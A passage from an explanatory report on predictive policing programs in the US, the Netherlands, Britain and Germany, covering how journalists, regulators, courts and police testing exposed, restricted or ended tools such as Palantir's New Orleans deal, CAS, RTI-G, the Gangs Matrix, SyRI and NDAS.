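The agreement doesn't fully support either version. It says police may knock on an innocent person's door only as any member of the public might, and that the checks on these residents "exceeded that implied license, including visits at night", which is very close to admitting a Fourth Amendment violation. It also says the checks "directly and substantially interfered" with family relationships, which is the test the court had applied to the First Amendment claim. The third statement, that the checks interfered with the residents' liberty interests, is weaker because the government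 may interfere with liberty if it follows a fair procedure. Two paragraphs later, the agreement says the sheriff "denies liability".

The agreement is therefore an official acknowledgement of what deputies did wrong, but not of legal responsibility for it. It came more than four years after the newspaper's investigation and nine years after the first list. The small payment is a poor measure of the program's harm, because the residents had chosen not to seek damages for mental suffering. The promise covers only the prolific offender program, not the list of schoolchildren.

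### The gift that bypassed New Orleans's council

New Orleans's arrangement with Palantir began in 2012. Police used the company's software to map connections between people. An analyst could start with a shooting victim and look for people who had shared an address, a car or an arrest with him. As with Chicago's first list, the theory was that violence spreads through such ties. Police used the results to investigate suspected gangs and to choose people for "call-ins", meetings where officials offered help with jobs and threatened prosecution if the violence continued.

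The journalist Ali Winston revealed the arrangement in The Verge, a technology news site, in February 2018. He used documents and interviews to show that Palantir had donated the software to Mayor Mitch Landrieu's anti-violence program. James Carville, a political consultant and paid adviser to Palantir, had helped set up the arrangement.

A city council usually learns about new police technology when someone asks it to approve the cost. Because Palantir donated its technology, the mayor of New Orleans could accept it without a public procurement process. Council members whom The Verge contacted did not know the city had any relationship with Palantir. The company still benefited from the donation, because it could cite its work in New Orleans when selling to other police departments.

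About two weeks after the article, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement. This was one of the fastest endings of any program described here, but also one of the easiest. The latest extension was due to expire that February, so nobody had to cancel anything. The city also had no money at stake, and Landrieu was leaving office in May. The article probably made another extension politically difficult. The council banned predictive policing in 2020.

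The disclosure also raised questions about past convictions. Defence lawyers in gang cases said prosecutors had never mentioned Palantir. One of them sought the records to try to win a new trial for a client convicted of gang racketeering. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence, and a Palantir chart might qualify if it showed that the defendant had only weak ties to a gang, or that someone else had stronger ones. But the defendant would first have to persuade a judge that the police had used the software in his case, which is difficult without the records.

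### What could a newspaper show that a court could not?

The Pasco reporters could investigate more of the program than the lawsuit covered. They counted 946 people, although only four residents sued, and found the schoolchildren's list, which was not part of the residents' case. They could also ask whether crime had fallen more than in neighbouring areas, although the constitutional claims did not depend on the answer. They could publish within a year, while the lawsuit lasted almost four.

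The reporters were limited by what the sheriff would release. He could refuse to say when people joined the list, refuse interviews, and dismiss his former deputies as liars. In court, his office had to produce emails and performance reviews and defend its account against other evidence. The lawsuit also won a promise that a judge can enforce, which no newspaper can obtain. But because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the visits were unconstitutional, so people in other counties have no precedent to rely on.

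Neither the newspaper nor the lawsuit tested whether people on Pasco's list were more likely to commit crimes than similar people who were not on it. The residents' case did not depend much on the answer, because even an accurate score would not have entitled deputies to fine a teenager's mother over her chickens.

The order of events also mattered. In Pasco, the residents' lawyers cited the newspaper's earlier investigation when they sued. Defendants in New Orleans had already had their chance to question the evidence against them in court, but nobody had told them about the software.

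## Why did the Dutch police drop two algorithms?

From 2015 the Dutch police used one algorithm to estimate who would become violent and another to estimate where crime would happen. They withdrew the first, the Violence Risk Assessment Instrument (RTI-G, from its Dutch name), in August 2023, within three days of a critical news report. They kept the second, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), through a decade of studies and warnings, then quietly retired it in December 2025. Both times they gave much the same reason, that they could not show the tool was useful enough to keep.

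### How RTI-G scored people

RTI-G rated a person's risk of committing violence using factors such as age, sex, criminal record and earlier contacts with the police, according to Dutch News' *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023). Until 2017 it also used ethnic background, and automatically rated people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali origin as a higher risk.

The best public evidence of the weights is a question that Temmink, a Socialist Party member of parliament, put to the justice minister on 24 August 2023. Temmink cited an article that Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative news site, had published the day before, and asked why an Antillean background had raised a score as much as any one of these:

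- three violent offences in the past 12 months
- five other offences in the past four years
- illegal possession of a weapon in the past year

Under those weights, a man of Antillean origin with no violent offences would have scored the same as an otherwise identical man of Dutch origin who had committed three in a year. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het Risicotaxatie Instrument Geweld (RTI-G)*, the minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2023), did not dispute the weights but replied that ancestry must not count in such an assessment and that the police had removed it in 2017.

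Even without it, the scores could have been unfair, because the tool still counted police contacts, as the Los Angeles list had. According to Follow the Money, the police never checked whether the remaining factors still gave higher scores to people of minority origin or from certain areas.

Officers considered a high score alongside police records and what they had heard on the street. They could then nominate the person for a "person-based approach", a plan the police carry out with other agencies. Dutch News reported that this could mean more frequent arrests and searches, confiscation of money and expensive belongings, and social workers trying to stop brothers and sisters "going the same way". The police told people about the plan, and at least one person challenged it in court and won. But a person can know about the plan without knowing that an algorithm contributed to it, or how.

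Marc Schuilenburg, a professor of digital surveillance at Erasmus University Rotterdam, read the police's written justification for the algorithm. According to Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*, the justification lacked proper information about the data, the choice and weighting of risk factors, the model's validation and any check for bias. Schuilenburg also said nobody had revisited the risk factors since the tool was designed.

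Finding this problem took much less data than testing Chicago's list or PredPol in Plainfield. The gaps in the paperwork were enough to show that the police had no good evidence for the tool, so nobody had to match scores with later crimes, but it still took eight years for the public to find out.

### Why the police gave up RTI-G so quickly

The police first told Follow the Money that they would review the algorithm, but by 26 August they had withdrawn it. A spokeswoman said there were doubts about its usefulness and it was unclear whether officers were still using it, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023). Because of the same doubts, the police cancelled a plan to re-examine the algorithm's validity.

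The article almost certainly determined the timing. It also came at a bad moment for the police, because the Dutch tax office's risk profiles had wrongly forced thousands of people to repay benefits, and a court had ruled against a welfare-fraud system in 2020. The police had little to lose and were unlikely to fight for the algorithms, because they did not know whether officers used them.

The withdrawal then became a reason not to investigate. Members of parliament had asked how many people the algorithm rated as high-risk, how many of them had Antillean, Moroccan or Somali backgrounds, and how often officers had searched someone because of a score. On 13 October the minister replied that the police had no figures because their systems did not store the score reports that officers could consult.

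In a second set of answers that day, *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister*, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2023) conceded that she could not rule out discrimination before 2017. Nobody had studied whether the tool reinforced existing assumptions about people from poorer neighbourhoods, and nobody would now that it was out of use. When asked for an independent human rights assessment, she answered only that the police had stopped using the tool.

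She also said that officers always interpreted the scores and never relied on them alone. That may be true, but without stored scores it is very hard to check.

Seven weeks after the article, her answers officially confirmed that the police could not show that the tool was useful, necessary or of good quality. The answers did not reveal how often its predictions were wrong. Researchers could perhaps still have recalculated old scores from police records and compared them with what people went on to do, but the police had just cancelled the study most likely to try this.

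### Why a third tool survived

In January 2025 Follow the Money published a similar article about Preselect Recidive, with a headline that called the tool unreliable. The University of Amsterdam developed it in 2013 to estimate whether a young suspect questioned by the police will reoffend. Its inputs include age, sex, offences, earlier police contacts, and how often the police have recorded other people in the household as suspects. The police, prosecutors, the child protection board and Halt, an agency that handles minor youth offences, use the result when deciding whether the young person needs a fuller assessment.

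The state secretary for justice, T.H.D. Struycken, accepted several criticisms in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025). A periodic check took from 2019 to 2023 because of problems obtaining data, and it found that the model had become slightly less accurate. Some places had used the scores for unintended purposes, and some young people never learned their result. He had also asked the researchers to examine whether using sex and household members as inputs could be discriminatory.

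He nevertheless kept the tool in use and promised a revised version by the end of 2025. The agencies that used it wanted to keep it, and an independent committee advised doing so. Both could cite published research, whereas RTI-G had no convincing validation and apparently few users.

Struycken wrote that even the weakened model predicted reoffending better than a professional could without it. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because he seems to have drawn the claim from international guidelines and not from a direct comparison with Dutch professionals. If he was right, withdrawing the tool at once could have worsened decisions about young suspects. The police faced no such argument over RTI-G.

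### How CAS scored a square

Like PredPol, CAS predicted where crime would happen, but the police built it themselves, starting in Amsterdam. Home burglary was an obvious target, with 8,257 incidents in the city in 2013, or about 160 a week, according to *CAS*, a presentation by Dick Willems of the Amsterdam police.

By November 2022, 160 local police teams across the country were using CAS against home burglary, 114 against theft from vehicles and 71 against nuisance by young people. Each team could use it for up to four problems.

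Dutch government bodies describe their algorithms on a public website, the national Algorithm Register. According to its *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry, the system divided a team's area into squares 125 metres on a side. Over a 12-week period, it counted incidents of a given crime in or around each square and known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. A logistic regression used these counts to estimate the probability of another incident in the near future.

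Suppose that the model for burglary starts every square at −6, adds 0.5 for each burglary in the 12 weeks, and adds 0.2 for each known burglary suspect living nearby. These weights are invented. The model converts the total, x, into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). If the forecast covers one week, three squares might look like this:

| Square | Burglaries | Suspects living nearby | Total (x) | Chance of a burglary |
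|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −6.0 | 0.25% |
| B | 3 | 0 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| C | 3 | 5 | −3.5 | 2.9% |

The system would highlight C first, although a burglary would be expected there in only about 3 weeks out of 100. Staff then combined the map with other police information and recommended where and when officers should go. They received new forecasts weekly.

### What data about residents did CAS use?

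Squares B and C have had the same number of burglaries, but C's risk is almost three times as high only because of who lives nearby. A forecast about a place can therefore depend heavily on police records about people, even when no names appear on the map.

This weakens the government's answer to the charge that CAS created a feedback loop. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), in *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, said that the police had deliberately based the crime data mainly on reports from the public rather than on what officers discovered themselves. That is a good answer for the count of burglaries, but a resident becomes a known suspect only when the police identify one. If extra patrols lead officers to identify more suspects living around C, C's score will rise even if burglaries do not. The register does not give the real weights, so the size of this effect is unclear.

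The answer is also less reassuring for youth nuisance than for burglary, because whether anyone reports teenagers in a square depends on how much the neighbours tolerate and whom they find threatening. The minister accepted that the public's reports could be biased.

Until the end of 2022, CAS also used figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, on each neighbourhood's income distribution, age and household composition, and socio-economic status. A later justice minister, Van Weel (2026), pointed out in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK) aan de Minister* that these figures contained no personal data. That addresses a privacy objection but not the worry about discrimination, because if a model predicts higher risk where incomes are low, a poor neighbourhood can get more police than a richer one with the same recorded crime. The figures also described whole neighbourhoods,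 so by themselves they could not show which square within one was most at risk.

The most sensitive figure was the percentage of "non-Western" immigrants. The police had been receiving it as part of a larger set of statistics, but Yeşilgöz-Zegerius said that CAS did not use it. After talks with the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and management, the police blocked such data from reaching them.

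### What did the reviewers examine?

CAS was one of the least secret systems of its kind. The national police academy evaluated a national pilot (Politieacademie, 2017). Students and doctoral researchers then did more than ten studies in four years, according to *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022). In April 2021, after a public records request, the police agreed to publish the system's variables and an outline of its code.

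The justice ministry's inspectorate examined the program's code in 2021. It found the program easy to follow, and thought that the code, data and documentation together gave a good picture of how the system worked. This was an advantage over most of the American programs, whose methods outsiders had to piece together. But the inspectorate had not set out to test whether the program's predictions were useful.

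According to Van Weel, Amnesty International warned that CAS could absorb and reinforce prejudice, that the reasons for its predictions were unclear, that combining so much data amounted to unlawful mass surveillance, and that nobody knew what the system contributed to safety. But the best-known Dutch investigation by Amnesty International (2020) examined a different project, in the city of Roermond, where an algorithm scored passing vehicles. It provides evidence of how Dutch police experimented with data, but not of how accurate CAS was.

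The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) had more authority. In May 2022 it published *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested"), which found that six of nine government algorithms, including CAS, fell short of the court's standards. The auditors concluded that the police did not check CAS sufficiently for bias. They had not examined the algorithm deeply enough to say whether discrimination had occurred, but they reported that the police used no variables that encouraged it.

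Within a week, Van Baarle and Mutluer (2022) asked parliament in *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Van Baarle en Mutluer* to call for urgent screening of the police's risk algorithms and the removal of possible bias. The minister told the police to check CAS again and to keep better records of such checks, but saw no need to switch it off. She noted that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective. She said most of the weaker ones existed too, but the police had not documented them well enough.

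She had a point, since missing records do not prove that the police skipped a check. But an unrecorded bias check is of little use to a member of parliament, or to a resident who wants to know why officers keep coming to the same street.

In November 2022 she also objected that the auditors had judged CAS against general European data protection rules instead of the Dutch Police Data Act. She could not say whether using the right law would have changed the result. The police had decided that CAS did not require a formal privacy assessment under that act, reasoning that its output did not identify anyone and that, after ten years of use, it was no longer new technology.

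They did agree to carry out some form of impact assessment. By June 2024 the register listed a Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for CAS and a yearly police review of the risks. The entry doesn't include any findings.

These reviews changed what went into CAS, and Van Weel said the police had adjusted the algorithm several times, partly because of outside concerns. The reviews did not establish whether the forecasts helped. The Court of Audit came closest to making the police answer that question, but it examined how well they controlled the system's risks, and they could respond by improving their controls.

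### How CAS ended

Around September 2024, the police began testing the legal, technical and ethical quality of their algorithms more systematically. CAS did not meet the new standards. The Algorithm Register listed it as "In use" in June 2024. On 12 December 2025 the status changed to "Out of use", with a note that the police had decided after an evaluation to phase it out from 1 December.

Anyone could have seen the change by rereading the entry, but few people had reason to. The newspaper NRC reported it more than ten weeks later, on 24 February 2026, and wrote in its headline that the police had quietly abandoned the algorithm. Two days later, a member of parliament, El Abassi, sent the minister a list of questions.

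One question was whether CAS had lacked clear goals, measurable criteria for success and formal quality standards. Van Weel did not deny that it had. In his reply of 30 March, he said that preventive measures are hard to measure and that CAS had helped several police teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear. He added that fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than the benefits justified. Another question was how many people the police had approached only because they were in a high-risk area. Van Weel gave no number, but said that officers always needed some other concrete reason to act.

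Crime prevention is hard to measure, but the Dutch police were unusually well placed to try. They owned the CAS software, so no company could withhold the data. With well over a hundred teams using it, they could have introduced it in some areas before others and compared the results. PredPol's founders ran a randomised trial with far fewer officers. Because the Dutch police could not say how much CAS helped, almost any serious repair was going to look too expensive.

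Follow the Money returned to the subject on 18 August 2026 with Debrauwer and Davidson's *Politie-algoritme 'voorspelde' jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* (2026) ("Police algorithm 'predicted' crime for years. Without evidence that it worked"). The article very probably concerns CAS, because the opinion piece *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (Drimble, 2026) opens by referring to documents about CAS that Follow the Money had requested, including some on a test in Amsterdam. If so, eight months after CAS closed, journalists were still trying to establish how well it had worked.

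The police's own review was the most direct cause of CAS's closure. Outside criticism probably contributed by raising the standards that CAS later failed, but CAS lasted another three and a half years after the Court of Audit's report, and the minister defended its use during that time. The police dropped RTI-G much faster and on less evidence. One likely reason is that many police teams were using CAS and some found it helpful, whereas the police weren't sure anyone still used RTI-G. Another is that RTI-G's formula had once added points for a person's ethnic origin, which was much harder to defend in public than a map of burglaries.

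## What have privacy regulators and courts forced police to change?

The Dutch police chose to drop RTI-G and CAS. In other cases, privacy regulators and courts have forced changes. London's police removed more than 1,400 names from a list of alleged gang members, first after an order from the privacy regulator and later because of a lawsuit. A court in The Hague stopped a welfare-fraud system without seeing its scoring model, and Germany's constitutional court struck down parts of two state laws on police data analysis. Neither the regulator nor the courts measured how often the systems were wrong.

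### Who was on London's Gangs Matrix?

London's police created the Gangs Violence Matrix, usually called the Gangs Matrix, after the 2011 riots. They wanted to identify people at risk of committing gang-related crime or becoming victims of it, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. Officers added people based on intelligence linking them to a gang, scored their risk of violence, and put each person in a red, amber or green band.

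That intelligence could be weak. In Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), Lana Adamou, a lawyer for the civil liberties group, said police had added people because of who their friends were, where they lived, or because they had been victims of crime. She represented people suing the police, but the privacy regulator had also found that the list did not properly separate victims from offenders.

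According to Adamou, the police shared the list with the Home Office (which handles immigration), local councils, the benefits department, housing providers, schools and the driver-licensing agency. Liberty said this put people at risk of eviction, exclusion from school, loss of benefits and deportation. Even people listed as victims could face these consequences.

In 2018, 78% of the people on the Gangs Matrix were Black and 87% belonged to an ethnic minority, according to ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix*. Those figures alone can't show how much of the imbalance came from police bias, because that depends on who was involved in gang violence. But Liberty said the police accepted in 2022 that Black people were disproportionately represented and that efforts to address this had failed. In the latest review at that time, 80% of the people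 listed were Black.

### What the privacy regulator ordered

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, began investigating the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. Amnesty published its own report in May 2018. That November the ICO issued an enforcement notice, a legally binding order to fix breaches of data protection law, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*.

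The investigation found failures at almost every stage:

- The police did not distinguish victims from offenders and shared too much data with other organisations, according to IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*.
- They had never assessed the list's effect on privacy, although it dated from 2012, and they had not encrypted the data.
- They kept informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria for the Matrix.
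- For several years, nobody at headquarters had effectively overseen or audited it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*.

The informal lists were especially serious because they partly defeated the purpose of removing people from the Matrix. After an officer took a man's name off the official list, colleagues could still treat him as a gang member. Someone who checked only the official database would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

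The ICO demanded changes to how police used the Matrix but did not order them to close it. In its announcement, which the privacy blogger Dissent (2018) reposted in *UK ICO finds Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix breached data protection laws*, the ICO accepted that the database had a valid purpose but objected to police using it inconsistently. The police had six months to comply. They removed 374 people from the database, and the ICO said they had met its demands.

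Throughout this period, the police maintained that the Matrix complied with the Human Rights Act. The notice concerned data protection law, so satisfying the ICO did not settle whether the Matrix complied with that Act.

### Did the list prevent violence?

The police told BBC News that their use of the Matrix "saved lives", and the Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022) later described such tools as "essential in protecting the public". Neither claim is evidence of what would have happened without the Matrix.

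The more specific evidence came from the office of London's mayor, whose 2018 review also identified shortcomings in the Matrix. According to Awate Suleiman, a musician and writer quoted in Liberty's announcement who later sued the police, the mayor's office said that being on the list led to fewer violent incidents and better lives, and that its researchers had allowed for the effects of people growing up and leaving violent surroundings. Suleiman rejected this and said the office could not explain how the list had helped. He opposed the Matrix, so his summary may not represent the research fairly.

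Any such study has to account for the fact that police list men just after a violent incident. Suppose 1,000 young men each have a 25% chance of a violent incident in any six months, whatever happened to them before. Police list the 250 who had an incident between January and June. Even if the police do nothing else, only about 62 of those 250 will have another between July and December, a fall of about 75%.

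Adjusting for age would not remove this effect, because the men are only six months older. The researchers would need to compare the listed men with similar men who had also just been involved in a violent incident but whom the police had not listed. RAND made a roughly similar comparison in Chicago and found no reduction in victimisation.

### A lawsuit by a man who was not on the list

Suleiman feared for years that he was on the Matrix. Police had arrested him for offences he did not commit, and he developed anxiety so severe that at times he could not leave his house. He spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether the police had listed him. They told him that they had not, but only after he began legal proceedings.

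Secrecy harmed him in a way that no audit of the Matrix database would have found, because its files did not mention him.

In February 2022, Liberty brought a legal challenge for Suleiman and UNJUST UK, a group that campaigns against injustice in policing. They argued that the Gangs Matrix discriminated against Black people. The Met settled that November, days before the hearing. By then it had removed more than 1,100 people from the Matrix and promised a "complete redesign", according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*.

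Under the settlement, people could apply to find out whether they were on the list. The police could refuse only for specified reasons, and the ICO would review a refusal at the applicant's request. People removed from the list could also ask what data the police had held on them. But Liberty warned that hundreds of people might never know they had reason to ask.

Liberty said the police had admitted operating the Matrix unlawfully and breaching the right to private and family life. As with the Pasco County lawsuit, the settlement meant that no judge ruled on the evidence. It also produced no judgment on the discrimination claim that people listed by other police forces could use.

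The second removal came after the ICO had accepted that the police were complying with its notice, and it cut the remaining list by nearly two-thirds. The police had apparently corrected how they handled the data without asking whether they needed to list so many people.

In February 2024, almost 15 months after the case ended, the police announced that they would stop using the Matrix and replace it, according to Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024). The lawsuit probably did more to end the Matrix than the ICO's notice, after which the police kept using it for another five years. But the police never conceded that the Matrix failed to reduce violence.

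### How a Dutch court ruled on a model it could not see

Secrecy delayed Suleiman's answer, but it helped the people who sued over SyRI (System Risk Indication) in the Netherlands. SyRI combined records from the tax office, benefits agencies, councils and other bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. It was not a police system, and the government insisted it did not predict whether someone would commit an offence. However, the police and prosecutors could request its reports on individuals.

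According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a processing agency replaced names and addresses with codes, then checked the records against a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones. If a total passed a cut-off, the agency restored the person's identity and sent the data to government analysts, who decided whether to issue a risk report marking the person as worth investigating.

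The government gave a few examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year. It kept the actual signs and the rest of the model secret, even from the judges, because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

A coalition that included human rights lawyers and privacy groups sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation later joined the case on its side. The judges ruled in the coalition's favour on 5 February 2020. Their reasoning went as follows:

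1. **There was an interference with private life.** Agencies could use a risk report for up to 20 months, and it could stay on a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person about it. This was a significant effect even if no penalty followed.
2. **The government had a legitimate reason.** Fraud cost a lot of money and weakened support for the benefits system. The coalition argued that SyRI had not been effective, but the judges held that the government did not have to establish its effectiveness beforehand.
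3. **A good reason was not enough.** Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the benefits had to be in fair balance with the loss of privacy. A government using new technology had a special responsibility to get this right.
4. **There was a risk of discrimination.** SyRI could use 17 broad categories of data, and the government had applied it only in "problem" districts. It might therefore connect fraud with low income or an immigrant background.
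5. **Nobody outside could check whether the model avoided this.** The government called it a "simple decision tree" and said that inspectors had validated it, but supplied nothing that would let the judges verify either claim.
6. **Other safeguards did not make up for the secrecy.** No independent body reviewed a whole project in advance. Each agency decided only whether its own data were necessary.
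7. **The law therefore failed the test of fair balance.** The judges declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

The court treated the impossibility of checking SyRI as a failing in its own right, without finding that the system discriminated against anyone or that its scores were wrong. Secrecy was therefore a poor defence, because the government could not use the details it withheld to show that the system was fair.

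The judges did not rule out keeping parts of a model secret if other legal safeguards compensated. They also refused to order the release of SyRI's models, noting that the coalition could seek them through a separate administrative procedure. A government could satisfy much of the ruling by adding independent review and notifying people, without making its predictions more accurate.

### What right did Germany's court protect?

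The German case also depended on what a law allowed. In 2017, the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis system made by Palantir, and named it hessenDATA. The state parliament passed a law specifically for it in 2018. By late 2022, 2,099 people had access, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023). Hamburg passed a very similar law in 2019 but had not yet used it.

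The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, challenged Hesse's law. The group and partners including a journalists' union filed a complaint against Hamburg's law in November 2020, according to its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

The complaints relied on the right to "informational self-determination", which protects people's control over their personal data. German courts derive it from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. Under this right, police who lawfully collected information for one purpose must still justify using it for another.

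A woman who witnesses a car accident might give an officer her name and address. Years later, software could connect her address with a suspect's and flag her as a possible associate, though she has given the police no reason to investigate her. No officer would have found the connection by reading the accident report. The judges treated this kind of analysis as a separate intrusion because it can create new information about people from old records.

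The example is realistic for Hesse, where the system automatically imported the police's case files, which included witnesses, people who had filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. When the judges asked how the police would limit the use of these files, the state's interior ministry replied that nobody in them was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

### How the judges graded intrusiveness

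The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the more intrusive an automated analysis is, the stronger the police's grounds for it must be, but it did not ban such analysis. An analysis is more intrusive if the police can use more people's data, search without a specific suspect, or use methods prone to error or discrimination. It is also more intrusive if outsiders can't retrace how the software reached its results.

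In simplified form, the requirements are:

| Intrusion | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious, such as detailed personal profiles | An identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty |
| Less serious, because the law limits the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to a fairly important interest, or the protection of an especially important one |
| Minor, such as finding dangerous places without producing personal information | Possibly only the normal limits on reusing the data |

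To show an "identifiable danger", police need specific facts suggesting what kind of incident might happen, who might be involved, and that it might happen within a foreseeable time. General experience is not enough. A high score on a list like Chicago's would probably not meet this test on its own, because it reflects what happened to people with similar records and does not point to a particular incident.

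The judges said that an intrusion is particularly serious when a machine rates how dangerous a named person is. They objected less to predictions about places. A map like the Dutch CAS might therefore fall into the lowest grade of intrusion because it named nobody, although CAS used the addresses of known suspects to calculate the risks.

### Why the law fell but the software survived

Both state laws allowed analysis "in justified individual cases" to prevent certain serious crimes. They set almost no limits on the data or methods and did not require an identifiable danger. Their wording would have allowed self-learning software that rated how dangerous individuals were. On 16 February 2023, the judges ruled these provisions unconstitutional.

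Hesse's police said that in practice they used the preventive power only when they suspected that someone had already committed a serious crime and expected similar crimes to follow. The judges replied that the seriousness of an intrusion depends on what the law permits, even if the police do not intend to use all their powers or the technology to use them fully does not yet exist.

This approach helped the complainants because they did not need to know how Palantir's software worked or prove that it had harmed anyone. The judges could strike down Hamburg's provision before the police had used it, whereas an accuracy test would have required results from its use.

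In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its provision until 30 September 2023, under certain conditions. Hesse's police had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger people's lives or safety or the state's security, and justify each analysis in writing. They could not include data from phone tapping, undercover officers or similarly intrusive methods.

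The ruling also left in place a second power, which let police analyse data to avert a danger to certain legal interests. Hesse used that power in about 2,000 of its 14,000 cases a year. In the other 12,000, it used the preventive power that the judges had restricted.

Hesse rewrote its law in 2023 and kept the software. Other states also treated the ruling as guidance. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said he would use it to draft a legal basis for the state's planned analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria passed its law in 2024. In July 2025, the civil liberties group that had challenged Hesse and Hamburg filed a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's law, arguing that it still exposed people to analysis without sufficient grounds.

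The German ruling therefore changed the conditions for using the software more than it reduced the number of states that wanted it. That change is still substantial if police follow the conditions, but doing so requires reliable records. At the hearing in December 2022, all sides agreed that the police were not labelling data to show how they had obtained it. Without those labels, software can't reliably exclude information from a phone tap.

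### Why legal review rarely tests accuracy

Regulators and courts can find a missing privacy assessment or an unlimited legal power by reading documents, but measuring accuracy requires following people with high and low scores and recording what happens to them. The ICO did not need to measure the accuracy of the gang list to establish that London's police were sharing too much data. Its finding would have been the same if the list had been perfectly accurate, because accuracy would not entitle a landlord to see the names of crime victims.

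The German judges did count error rates as part of intrusiveness, and said that complex software might require a law providing for checks on its performance over time. They did not specify those checks or decide whether existing oversight was adequate, because the admissible part of the complaint concerned only the grounds for using the software.

A legal victory therefore doesn't show whether a program reduces crime. A useless system could pass legal review if it had careful records, narrow data sharing and an independent reviewer, and a fairly accurate one could fail because its operators kept it secret. People who want to know whether a program works need other evidence, which courts will seldom produce unless the law makes effectiveness part of the case.

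Legal review also depended heavily on campaigners to get started. Amnesty International UK's *Gangs Matrix* quoted Tanya O'Carroll, Amnesty's technology director, as saying that the ICO's investigation "confirms a lot of our own findings". Unlike the campaigners, the ICO could order the police to change and then check whether they had. In the Hague case, the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, supported the coalition with a written submission, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

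Courts have to wait for someone to sue, and people cannot easily sue over data they do not know the police hold. The ICO could have started its investigation without a complaint, but the Matrix had existed for about five years before Amnesty brought it to the regulator's attention.

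## When did testing by police and their researchers stop a system?

Police hold both the scores and the crime records, so they can measure whether a prediction is right, which courts seldom do. In early 2020 a British police team building a model of serious violence found a mistake in its own work before any officer had used the scores. An ethics committee then advised against the replacement model and published its reasons. Other police forces in Britain, the United States and Germany tested systems that were already in use, and their results were less decisive.

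### Who would commit a first knife or gun offence?

The British model, Most Serious Violence (MSV), belonged to the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS). The Home Office funded NDAS, and West Midlands Police led it for eight police forces and the National Crime Agency. A local ethics committee reviewed the plans. The region's police and crime commissioner (PCC), an elected official who oversees the force, published the committee's papers.

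According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), MSV scored people who were already known to the police but had never committed serious violence with a gun or knife. It was meant to predict which of them would be charged with a first such offence in the next 24 months. The developers used crime, intelligence, custody and organised-crime records from four forces to build three kinds of indicator:

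- past behaviour, such as a person's number of offences, times as a victim and mentions in intelligence reports
- how closely the wording of reports resembled language about guns and knives, on a scale from 0 to 1
- how closely the person was linked to people charged with serious violence

They left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce bias. They tried three methods, and the best performer was a "random forest", which combines the results of many decision trees.

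The developers trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. They reported a precision of 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire, meaning that this share of the people flagged as high-risk went on to commit the offence. West Midlands PCC's *NDAS An overview* (2019), the slides for the committee's November 2019 meeting, gave a single figure of 73%.

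These figures were remarkably high for such a rare event. The builders of Chicago's list had reported only 29% for their 400 highest-ranked people, even though they counted victims as well as offenders. MSV's task was also harder, because people who have never committed serious violence have no record of it for a model to use.

The team told the committee that it had found no significant problems with the data and that the model should go into use. It said inaccurate forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights" because officers would make the decisions. It was still looking for an independent evaluator. An outside reviewer had suggested training the model on equal numbers of people who did and did not offend, but when the team tried this, precision fell significantly. The team blamed the loss of data, though the fall was also a hint that the headline figure depended on how the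 team had assembled the dataset.

### The coding error

In March 2020 the team reported a coding error in the definition of the training dataset, which it had found while refining the model's inputs for live use, according to West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020). The team now said that the available data could not identify people before a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision". It gave no corrected percentage to compare with the earlier 54% and 74%.

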